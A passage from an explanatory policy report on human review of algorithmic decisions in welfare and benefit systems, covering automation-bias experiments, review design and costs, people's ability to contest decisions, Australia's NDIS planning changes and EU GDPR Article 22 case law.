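Participants tended to dislike the designs that best protected them from deferring to the AI. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such designs better than consumers do. People who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't both got better at finding the ingredient, but only the first group clearly benefited on the stricter measure.

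In the most relevant recent test, *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help SNAP applicants. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. Most of the caseworkers saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

In one experiment, caseworkers without suggestions answered 49 per cent of questions correctly, and those with suggestions from the best chatbots answered 76 per cent correctly. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and many must have abandoned a correct answer they would otherwise have given. Requiring them to answer before seeing the suggestion might have helped, though the experiment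 did not test this.

The same experiment suggests a risk in asking caseworkers for their own answer before they see the chatbot's. On hard questions, unaided caseworkers got 22 per cent right. Those whose chatbot was always right got only 65 per cent, so they rejected a lot of good advice. People who have already committed to an answer may reject even more.

### What to show with the score

There is little good evidence that giving officials an explanation along with a score makes them less likely to defer to it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better. Some increased trust in wrong recommendations, even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

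Explanations did help in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which reports one study of 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and another of 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and full ones reduced it further, probably because anyone can check a path or a spelling once an explanation points to it. An official cannot do the same with a chart showing that "household history" contributed 30 per cent of a score. "The former partner is still listed at this address" is a much better explanation, because it makes a specific claim that the phone note contradicts.

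Showing reviewers that an AI is uncertain has similar limits, because it doesn't tell them the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested what happened when people saw an AI's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, 61 per cent still adopted its suggestion.

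People may also avoid an explanation that is one click away. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which people acting as loan officers could find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. The explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part, and many chose not to look, especially when their bonus depended on repayment. An agency should therefore put the evidence on the main screen, but should not expect this to be enough if officials have targets that reward ignoring it.

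Language-model summaries make deference harder to prevent, because an official may read the summary instead of the file. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a tool that condenses asylum interview transcripts, some of them 50 pages or longer. Checks found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool. However, technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilots don't show whether asylum officials would have caught them. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a statement had to search for the passage it came from.

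Giving officials the original file is a sensible precaution, because an official who sees only the notes a model has selected may miss important ones. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace the broad themes of a case but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, particularly in complicated cases.

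### Practice and planted errors

Experience may not teach reviewers when to ignore a bad program. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, reported that people in a new experiment "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations", even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) appears to be a later, full account of the same experiment, and its detailed results are more complicated. Participants estimated the number of dots in 16 images, each containing between about 900 and 3,100. An algorithm gave them estimates by counting the dots in small patches near the edges and scaling up. These estimates were far too low because the dots were denser in the middle.

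| What participants received | Followed the algorithm | Accuracy of their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the method | Less | No better, possibly worse |
| Correct answer after each round | Less | Better |
| Both | Least | No significant change |

All three comparisons are with people who received neither the explanation nor the correct answers. The explanation did make people more sceptical, so the magazine's summary is a little too strong. But scepticism alone helped little, and Biermann and colleagues suggest that participants could tell the advice was biased but had no better estimate to replace it with. The correct answers may have helped partly because the last image's total is a useful starting point for guessing the next, whatever the algorithm advises.

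Benefit officials rarely learn whether their decisions were correct. If an official wrongly stops an allowance and the tenant doesn't appeal, the official hears nothing and may count the case as a success.

Planted errors could provide the missing feedback as well as measure detection, if the agency tells officials soon afterwards whether they caught them. They could also reduce the complacency that can follow a long run of correct outputs, though the evidence for this is indirect. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with a lower-quality AI spent more time on résumés and were less likely to automatically pick the candidate it recommended. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this effect. Planted errors might keep officials similarly alert without requiring a worse program.

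Testing one official fairly takes many cases with planted errors. If an official catches 10 errors out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be about 30 to 70 per cent. Catching 50 out of 100 narrows the range to about 40 to 60 per cent, but reviewing 100 cases at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. An agency would do better to pool the results across an office and use them for training. If it punishes officials for missing errors, they may override anything that looks odd.

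### Reasons and blame

Many agencies ask officials to explain an override but not an acceptance. Requiring a written reason for both removes one incentive to defer. In the earlier calculation of blame and effort, F (the extra work of an override) disappears, and the official overrides when

pB > (1 − p)C.

If the blame for a mistaken acceptance (B) is 1 and the blame for a mistaken override (C) is 10, the official now overrides when the chance of an error (p) exceeds 91 per cent, whereas before the official never did. This helps only in cases that are almost beyond doubt. If the agency also makes the two kinds of blame equal, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

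This argument is about incentives and needs to be tested in a real office. Officials could easily get around the rule by pasting "I agree with the recommendation" into every file. A better form would require officials to name the document that supports the decision, so that they have to open one.

To make the blame for accepting and overriding recommendations more equal, agencies need to protect staff who override. A practitioner interviewed for *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) worried that the record would eventually show what the tool had recommended, "but then you went and did something else". Agencies need a log of overrides to find faults in the program, but nervous caseworkers may fear it will be used to identify staff who disobeyed the program. An agency could reduce this fear by auditing acceptances and overrides at the same rate and promising not to discipline anyone for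 an override that was reasonable on the evidence in the file.

Such promises mean less where jobs are insecure. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI while the government was making some career officials removable at will. That change concerns policy posts, so it affects people who might have to tell an agency's leaders that their system is wrong. It doesn't directly affect the typical caseworker, because state employees handle most benefit claims.

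It makes sense to protect reasoned overrides, but encouraging overrides in general would probably add errors. Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but their decisions became less accurate.

### A reviewer who never sees the output

Some cases could go to a "blind" reviewer, who decides from the file alone and so cannot defer to the algorithm's output. In the meal experiment, participants without AI did much better than the others when the AI was wrong, but worse over all the meals. The SNAP caseworkers without a chatbot also did worse overall. Blind review of every case would therefore deprive officials of a lot of good advice.

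Blind review makes more sense for objections, because a second official can check evidence such as a lease without seeing the risk score. It is also useful for a random sample of ordinary cases. Suppose that blind reviewers reach the same decision as the program in 85 per cent of the sample, while officials who see its output agree with it in 98 per cent of similar cases. The 13-point gap is an estimate of how much the output changes officials' decisions. Re-examining the disagreements would show whether those changes are for better or worse.

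Each blind review costs as much as deciding the case without a program. A blind reviewer who relies on the same outdated address record as the program will make the same mistake.

### The advice in "Rethinking the Loop"

Two American organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, published *Rethinking the Loop* in September 2025. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban based it on existing research, a workshop with officials, advocates and benefit recipients, and experience of challenging unjust systems. They admit to a "dearth of research" on what oversight should look like in practice. Readers can tell from the footnotes which advice rests on studies and which rests on judgment.

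| Recommendation for reviewing cases | Basis |
|---|---|
| Try showing the output only after staff make their own judgment | Experiment |
| Avoid describing the AI as if it were a person | Study of how this affects decisions |
| Tell staff how accurate the system is, and for whom | Experiment showing the problem, not that this solves it |
| Show the factors, their weights and the AI's confidence | Conceptual papers |
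| Do not reward speed | Scholarly argument |
| Give staff the raw information the claimant supplied | Judgment |
| Add staff and time as caseloads grow | Judgment |
| Train staff to resist automation bias | Judgment |
| Presume in the claimant's favour if late reviews cause delays | Judgment |

The advice about factors and weights is the weakest, because explanations have often failed in experiments. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that unnecessary explanations can do harm and tell agencies to experiment. They say nobody yet knows what the training should contain. They don't propose planted errors, blind reviewers or written reasons for acceptances. Much of the rest of their report is about giving benefit recipients a say in whether and how agencies use AI.

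The advice on time and incentives has little experimental support. It still matters because it addresses what went wrong in Polish job centres, and because an official with two minutes per case cannot follow most of the other advice. Agencies could gather better evidence themselves. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of human oversight before high-risk systems go into use. A benefits office could run such a trial by changing the order of two screens for half of its staff.

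### What a second look costs

Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced staff took under 5 minutes to check the income in a SNAP case and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Those checks look for errors in a file and don't include a conversation with the applicant.

Suppose that the housing office handles 10,000 possible stops a year. Before it had the program, an official spent 40 minutes on each one. The office bought the program expecting officials to spend 2 minutes confirming each recommendation. A real second look might take 17 minutes:

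| Step | Average minutes per case |
|---|---|
| Read the file and record a provisional judgment | 7.5 |
| Compare it with the output and write a reason | 2.5 |
| Call the tenant for 10 minutes, in half of the cases | 5 |
| Send 5% of cases to a blind reviewer for 40 minutes | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** |

At $40 an hour, the rate in Chohlas-Wood's simulation, and with a program that costs $120,000 a year to run, the annual budget looks like this:

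| | No program | Quick confirmation | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 6,667 | 333 | 2,833 |
| Staff cost | $266,667 | $13,333 | $113,333 |
| Program cost | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Saving | – | $133,333 | $33,333 |

The second look takes up three-quarters of the time saved. It also limits caseloads. In six hours of casework a day, an official can properly review about 21 cases or quickly confirm 180. A manager who expects 60 cases a day makes it impossible for most of them to get a second look, even if the procedure requires one.

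The extra $100,000 may still be well spent. If 1,000 of the recommended stops are wrong, and quick confirmation corrects 80 of them while the second look corrects 240, as in the earlier illustrations, each additional correction costs $625. A tenant who wrongly loses $500 a month loses more than that within six weeks. But an office that counts only its own costs will prefer the quick confirmation.

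The time that summaries saved in the Home Office pilots could easily be lost to checking them. Asylum officials reported reviewing transcripts 23 minutes faster with a summary, a 32 per cent saving, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without one. This figure leaves out the time specialists spent checking the summaries. If a specialist needed 23 minutes for each, the department would save no staff time. If it dropped the specialists, officials would have to check the summaries against the transcripts themselves, which would also take up some of the 23 minutes.

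Agencies can lower the cost of review by pointing reviewers to possible errors. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, checking the riskiest SNAP cases without AI flags typically cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags for possible errors. Part of that difference comes from an assumption that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and searching one part of a file takes 10. Even with this cheaper review, people still need a way to add facts missing from their files.

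Even a targeted review can fall behind. If the housing office adopted the presumption in the claimant's favour, it would keep paying the rent allowance until an official had looked at the case. The backlog would then cost the office money every month, giving its managers a good reason to hire more reviewers.

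## Whether affected people can reach the reviewer

Even an official with 17 minutes for each case and a well-designed screen may not know that the partner in the housing case moved out in March. The woman can supply that fact only if she knows about the decision, understands its grounds, is able to answer, and reaches an official with the power to change it.

### Finding out about the decision

Michigan's fraud system sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, so some people first learned they had been accused of fraud when the state took their tax refund. An agency can prevent this fairly cheaply by mailing a letter and following up when nobody replies.

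People are harder to help when an output affects them without leading to a formal decision. Suppose a program ranks 3,000 applicants for 200 flats. The applicant in 900th place hears nothing, and she can't tell whether an error has lowered her score or the queue is just long. A jobseeker whom a program doesn't select for extra help gets no refusal either. These people have nothing to appeal against unless the agency tells them how the program ranked them and on what facts.

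Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports on a 2024 workshop of American officials, technologists and advocates. The organisers consider notice necessary for contesting anything. They want agencies to tell people, in terms they can act on, when a computer has contributed to a decision about them. They also want agencies to announce a system before adopting it, while the public can still object to its design.

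### Grounds that a person can dispute

In Idaho, Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. An assessor records what each person needs help with, and a formula converts the answers into a yearly budget. Around 2011, many of these budgets fell sharply. The notices told people the new amounts but did not properly explain the cuts, and when lawyers asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret.

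The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012. The class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, eventually covered about 4,000 people, and the court made the state disclose the formula. Richard Eppink, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records it meant to build the formula on, because they contained data-entry errors or made no sense. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's way of setting budgets violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

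Someone appealing alone could have argued that her budget was too small, but not that the formula rested on bad data, because that emerged only through a lawsuit lasting several years. The problem continued after the settlement was approved in 2017, or at least people still remember it. At the 2024 workshop, a woman with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge the Idaho agency's decisions after it automated its assessments. The workshop's organisers recommend that government contracts bar suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

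However, disclosing a formula does not give everyone a usable explanation. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read an invented letter from their city that accused them of illegal holiday letting, mentioned a possible penalty of €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The scenario was based on a program that Amsterdam had designed to help staff prioritise tip-offs about illegal lets, but had not put into use.

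Participants also saw a list of the factors that had raised their risk score, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the tip-off was anonymous. One said, "Don't give me these numbers." They all wanted to know first why the city had picked them out, and they expected a concrete reason rather than a set of weights. A landlord who is told that a licence is missing can respond by sending it, whereas she can't do anything about her street code.

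Participants' interest in how the program worked depended on what they already knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly didn't want to hear about it, since they wouldn't have known how to use the information. Those with some technical background wanted to know about the data, which might reveal bias or a breach of privacy. Only people who had worked on fairness in AI thought of challenging the weights or the way the designers had built the program. A single explanation won't suit everyone, so an agency would do better to put the reason for the decision on the first page and the technical details on later pages.

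Participants thought the hardest accusation to answer would be one about a home they had never let. An owner with a licence can produce it, but an innocent owner without one has to prove that they never let the home. This was the main situation in which participants began to question the program as well as the result.

An earlier experiment by Yurrita and other colleagues, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), tested three safeguards that agencies often offer together: an explanation, human oversight of the algorithm, and the chance to contest the result. In the experiment, 267 people judged loan decisions in which these safeguards varied. They considered the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the result. Explanations improved their view of how well the lender had informed the applicant. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight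 affected either judgment.

The experiment measured only how fair a procedure seemed, and an agency might get equally good ratings for an appeal that almost nobody wins. Still, its result is a reason not to treat oversight and contestation as the same thing. In the later interviews, participants generally preferred a human reviewer when they imagined contesting a decision. They wanted somebody who would listen and look for a solution.

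### Being able to answer

Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises a 2024 study of what people do after a refusal. Naveena Karusala and colleagues interviewed 44 people involved with either affordable housing in the urban north-eastern United States or land ownership in rural South India. The interviewees included applicants, staff who run these services, and intermediaries such as lawyers, social workers and charity workers. None of the decisions involved an algorithm. The researchers wanted to know what already stops people from contesting a refusal, before anyone automates the service.

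Applicants needed to know why they had been refused, but this was often not enough for them to contest the decision. Some were afraid to, and others lacked the legal knowledge to turn the reason into an argument. For example, a tenant who learns that a landlord's old complaint counted against her may not know that she can challenge it, what evidence would help, or whether challenging it will make staff less friendly next time.

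Applicants who managed to contest a refusal usually had help. Karusala and colleagues call this help "accompaniment", a term from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer for open-ended support in dealing with institutions that are hard to use. Helpers made applicants feel safer, helped them write effective appeals, and pressed officials to respond. Many applicants in the American cities did not know whom to call. This was less of a problem in the Indian villages, where charity workers went door to door.

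We can't tell from the study how common each obstacle is. A refusal by an algorithm may also be easier to contest in some ways, for example if the program keeps a precise record of the reasons. But the fear and the lack of legal knowledge had nothing to do with software, so better explanations of software are unlikely to remove them. Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, told Harvard SEAS that the findings challenge a deeply held assumption in computing, that explanations are the most effective way to help people with a grievance. He suggests using algorithms to help applicants prepare their information and choose how to contest a decision.

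Education reduces these problems but does not remove them. Everyone Yurrita and colleagues interviewed had at least a bachelor's degree and was used to digital services, yet many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask the city questions for them. Some thought they could challenge the program itself only as a group. One said that if nobody else in their circle had received the letter, they wouldn't immediately try to discredit the AI.

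Without giving anyone new legal rights, an agency could add a box to most refusal letters that applicants tick to request a call from an adviser. Ticking a box is easier for a frightened applicant than calling a phone number at the bottom of the page. Karusala and colleagues recommend this kind of offer and more money for intermediaries, who would otherwise have more clients than they could help. They also want agencies to teach intermediaries how the algorithms work, so that advising people does not become harder.

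### An official who can change the result

Applicants in the same study often reached a human decision-maker and still had no influence. Some could not speak in a way that officials found convincing. In India, where the difference in power was especially large, officials might ignore applicants. Human review can therefore fail even when the official has full authority and no algorithm to defer to, and adding an algorithm does not make applicants more persuasive.

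In other cases the official listens but has no power to act, like the British council officers who could not lower a risk score. Australia may soon build the same limit into a much larger system. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) paid $51.5 billion in the year to June 2026 for support such as personal care, therapy and equipment. Staff currently decide which supports to fund for each participant. Anyone who disagrees can ask the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, for an internal review, and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

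The government plans to calculate each budget by a set method instead. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes the steps:

1. An assessor talks to the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and records how often they need support and how much.
2. A questionnaire covers other circumstances, such as living arrangements and help from family. Some participants also have detailed assessments of particular needs, for example for a prosthesis.
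3. Rules convert the results into categories of support and then into money. Help with daily activities might depend on an estimated number of hours, and a manual wheelchair on a set market price.
4. A member of staff, called a delegate, reviews the budget and approves the plan.

According to a summary by CathNews, the Guardian reported in December 2025 that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Guardian Australia also described an internal briefing at which one manager said that the tribunal would no longer be able to alter a plan, only send it back to the agency for another assessment. Another manager said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence from participants. Lyons (2025) reported in *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* that executives then confirmed to a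 Senate committee that most participants would lose the right to appeal to an outside body about their total funding.

The government's description is more reassuring. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's January 2026 fact sheet, *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)*, participants keep the same two stages of review, and the tribunal keeps all the powers of the original decision-maker. Reviewers can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether staff applied the budget method correctly. They can also arrange a full or partial reassessment, which may raise or lower the assessed needs.

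These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a delegate has to follow the method, a tribunal with the same powers must follow it too. Suppose an assessor correctly records that a man needs help with showering every day, and the method allows half an hour for this, but his showers take over an hour because of muscle spasms. If the rules make no exception for him, he has a right to a review but no useful argument to make in it, because the assessment is accurate and the calculation is correct.

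The American workshop's organisers recommend that people should always be able to present relevant facts that an automated process left out. They assume that the law sets a general standard, such as medical necessity, and that the program is one way of applying it. The Australian plan would put the method itself into legally binding rules, which would leave reviewers much less room to consider anything else. In a joint statement, Disability Representative Organisations raised a similar concern that automation was being introduced along with narrower grounds for review.

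In support of the change, the department says that the lack of a standard assessment has produced inconsistent decisions and more disputes at the tribunal. When officials have wide discretion, participants who argue well or can pay for expert reports are likely to get more. A fixed method would treat people who never complain the same as people who do. But this helps those who don't complain only if the method is accurate. A mistake in it would affect everyone with the same needs, and a tribunal would have little power to correct it.

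By late 2026 nobody had received a real budget under the new method. The government had planned to start in mid-2026 but postponed this to April 2027 for adults. It expects to move all participants over by December 2030. The rules were still in draft, and the department had promised details of the calculations after more testing. The NDIA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) for September records more than 3,000 simulated assessments. The final rules could still give delegates or the tribunal more freedom.

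A law passed by Parliament in August 2026 makes it harder to ask for a full reassessment before the scheduled date. Participants need to show a significant and ongoing change in their needs or circumstances, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). Only the participant, a plan nominee or a child's representative can make the request, which presumably rules out helpers without formal status. The agency has 90 days to decide whether to carry out the reassessment. Its earlier service standard was 21 days, which it met in only 32 per cent of cases in the June quarter.

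### Who appeals

The existing Australian scheme publishes unusually good figures on appeals. The figures cover decisions made mostly by people, but they give an idea of how many participants in a large benefits system object. The NDIA's *NDIS Quarterly Report* (2026) for June covers changes to people's plans in the last quarter of 2025. Of these changes, 12.3 per cent led to an internal review, and 18.1 per cent of those reviews led to a tribunal case, so about 22 of every 1,000 plan changes reached the tribunal.

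This is more than 40 times the rate at which unlawful Robodebt debts reached a tribunal, even though many plan changes are presumably correct or welcome. One reason may be that NDIS participants depend on their plans every day and deal with the agency for years, whereas people sent a Robodebt letter faced a one-off demand for money, often over jobs they barely remembered.

Many participants stop after the first refusal. In the June quarter the agency closed 11,886 internal reviews and changed the decision in 3,047 (26 per cent). If that rate applied to the 123 reviews above, about 91 people would get no change. At most 22 of them would go on to the tribunal, so at least 69 would give up or accept the result.

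Some of those 69 probably should have continued. About 67 per cent of the cases that left the tribunal in the June quarter ended by agreement, and only 3 per cent received a decision after a full hearing. An agreement may not give participants what they asked for, and people who go on may have stronger cases than those who stop. But the agency acknowledges that new evidence at the tribunal is one reason its decisions change, and some of the people who stopped must have had such evidence too.

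Continuing with an objection takes time and confidence. The agency aims to finish internal reviews within 60 days, but did so in only 48 per cent of cases in the June quarter. AIHW's statistics page *NDIS participants capacity to self-advocate* reports that 39 per cent of participants feel able to stand up for themselves. Nobody seems to have published separate appeal rates for participants who feel able to and those who don't, but the rates probably differ.

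Legal help is also scarce. New tribunal cases rose from 1,171 in the June quarter of 2024 to 2,522 two years later. In *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026), National Legal Aid welcomed $14.7 million over two years to extend a temporary funding increase. Divided among the 9,521 new tribunal cases in the year to June 2026, one year's share of that money would add about $770 a case to the programme's other funding, enough for only a few hours of a lawyer's time.

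In an invented example of how small disadvantages add up, an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, and 200 of the people affected have an adviser. Each percentage in the table applies only to people who passed the previous step.

| | With an adviser (200 people) | Without one (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the decision | 95% | 80% |
| Understand its grounds | 90% | 50% |
| Can answer | 80% | 40% |
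| Reach someone who can change it | 90% | 50% |
| **Pass every step** | **62% (123 people)** | **8% (64 people)** |

People with advisers make up a fifth of those wronged but two-thirds of those whose objections reach somebody with power. If the agency wrote much clearer letters, so that 90 per cent of people without advisers understood the grounds, 115 of them would get through instead of 64. If it instead gave each of them an adviser as effective as those the others have, about 490 would. The imbalance in who gets through would also give the agency a misleading picture of its errors, because a fault that mostly affected people without advisers could look rare in the objections it received.

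### Asking before deciding

People who never appeal can still benefit if an official checks the facts with them before the decision takes effect. Some American housing applicants in Karusala's study had a right to explain their circumstances before a refusal based on a criminal record. An applicant could say that a conviction was 15 years old without having to write an appeal. In India, officials could consider applicants for another piece of land when the one they wanted was not available, which avoided some refusals.

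Several of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. They thought it unfair that an innocent person has to correct the city's mistake, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. One wanted the AI to be "contested by the employees before they send you the letter". Another suggested that the city contact the owner before issuing any warning, explain why the program had flagged the property, and discuss whether the flag was a mistake. If it was, the reviewer would stop the program from flagging the same person again.

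Suppose that officials in the invented agency phone everyone before making an unfavourable decision, and reach 560 (70 per cent) of the 800 people without advisers. Even if only half of those 560 felt able to give a useful answer, 280 people would have put their case to an official, compared with 64 under a system that waits for objections. The official would still have to believe them and act on what they say.

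Calling everyone is expensive, so Karusala suggests that an algorithm should request more information, or refer the case to a human reviewer, when an applicant is close to the line between approval and refusal. That would miss errors in cases far from the line, such as the one about the woman's old address, so an agency should also call people who stand to lose a lot.

In the new Australian process, assessors are supposed to go over the information with participants at the end of the meeting, before the decision is made. Participants will also receive a copy of the report and can raise concerns about it. This could catch many mistakes, especially if participants bring a relative or an advocate, as they are allowed to. But they will receive the budget only as part of the approved plan. The agency could send them a draft of the calculation first, so that the man with muscle spasms could point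 out the half-hour allowance before anyone approved it.

Whether his comment would change anything depends on the delegate's powers. If the rules fix the allowance at half an hour, a sympathetic delegate could only report the problem to the people who write the rules.

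## What the law requires of human review

A law can require an agency to put a competent official in charge of its system, whether or not anyone complains. It can also give people a right to demand human intervention, an explanation or an appeal. The requirement can help claimants who never object, but a regulator usually has to enforce it. Claimants have to know about the right and use it themselves.

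An agency can sometimes satisfy either kind of law with very little review. Suppose a program flags benefit claimants for possible fraud, and an official approves 200 flags a day. Each approval suspends a claimant's payments until they prove what they earn. In six hours of casework, the official has 108 seconds for each flag. The official has signed every suspension, but it is doubtful whether there is *meaningful human involvement*, the legal idea that a reviewer must have real authority, competence and information.

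### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) follows the scholars Mendoza and Bygrave in splitting the rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it rests *solely* on the processing of data, that processing is automated, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Suspending a benefit clearly has such effects. The processing doesn't have to involve machine learning, so a European system like Robodebt, which used only division, could have fallen under Article 22.

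The ban does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. Governments mostly need the third exception. Germany's administrative procedure law, for example, lets authorities issue fully automated decisions when legislation permits them and they involve no discretion.

When an automated decision is based on consent or a contract, Article 22 guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, and the EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted that phrase to include the same three rights. Human intervention can be simple. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of a phone line on which a customer can ask a human to reconsider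 an automated decision about her insurance. Such a phone line would also be enough for the woman in the housing case, if the person who answers can restart the payment.

Article 22's weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its three rights disappear once a person takes a real part in the decision. An agency therefore has a reason to add a reviewer who rarely disagrees, and if nobody exposes the pretence, claimants end up with fewer rights than if the agency had openly automated everything. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, written before the Court's important rulings, calls the earlier EU version of the rule a "dead letter". It predicts that Article 22 will achieve little more, because most systems supplement human judgment and so appear to fall outside it.

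In joint guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If somebody routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the fullest official account of what counts as a solely automated decision.

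The official with 200 flags a day may well have the authority to reject them, and perhaps some training, but cannot have considered all the relevant data. At the 7.5 minutes per file that Chohlas-Wood cites for a broad check, 200 files would take 25 hours. Under the guidelines, most of these approvals therefore look like token gestures.

Whether 108 seconds is enough to review a flag depends on what the reviewer has to check. It would be plenty if each flag reported that a claimant had died and displayed the death certificate, but it is much harder to defend when the program infers fraud from a pattern of earnings.

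Asking whether the computer could have acted alone doesn't help much either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes people who form part of how a process reaches its decisions from people who can only veto or change what it would otherwise do. The distinction is useful for describing a design. No payment stops until the official clicks, so the official is part of how the process reaches its decisions. But the paper accepts that its causal analysis doesn't settle what legally counts as a decision, and the official's click can be necessary without involving any judgment.

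### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant, OQ, who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked the agency to explain, it disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that the lenders who were its customers made the decisions.

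The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application with a low score. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

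Governments often divide the work as in *SCHUFA*, with a central unit that scores people and a local office that acts on the scores. If a local official approves 198 of every 200 flags, *SCHUFA* gives claimants a good argument that the central unit has already made the decision. The argument is still by analogy, because the case concerned a private agency and a contract. The Court also didn't specify how often a recipient must follow a score for the score to count as the decision. An office that agrees with 99 per cent of flags may have checked them and found that the program is excellent.

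Approving a flag may only open an investigation. A Dutch court considered a similar situation in 2020, in a case described in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). The case concerned SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to report people at increased risk of fraud. The human rights group NJCM and its fellow claimants argued that submitting a risk report was a decision under Article 22. The court agreed that a report significantly affected the person, though it had no legal effect. It declined to say whether Article 22's definition of automated decision-making applied.

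The claimants won anyway, because the court found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court treated the effect of a risk report as one relevant factor. People who object to a fraud flag may therefore do better to challenge the whole scheme than to argue about the word "solely", although they would need lawyers and an organisation willing to bring the case.

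### An explanation the person can use

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check worked, and an Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already disclosed enough.

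The Court of Justice found this standard too low. Under Article 15, which gives people access to their data, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because ordinary people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

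In the housing case, a good explanation of that kind would be: "If our records had not listed your former partner at this address, the program would not have recommended stopping your allowance." The woman would then know to send the new lease. By contrast, the list of weights that Yurrita and colleagues showed their participants did not work for most of them and would probably fail the Court's test.

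The ruling also limits the kind of trade-secret defence that Idaho used for its Medicaid formula. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right and decides what to disclose.

The GDPR guarantees an explanation only for automated decisions, so an agency can decline to give one to a person accused of benefit fraud by answering that an official made the decision. National legislation may also restrict the right of access and Article 22 where this is necessary and proportionate for purposes such as taxation and social security, so a fraud department may be able to withhold some details of how it selects people.

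### Duties under the AI Act

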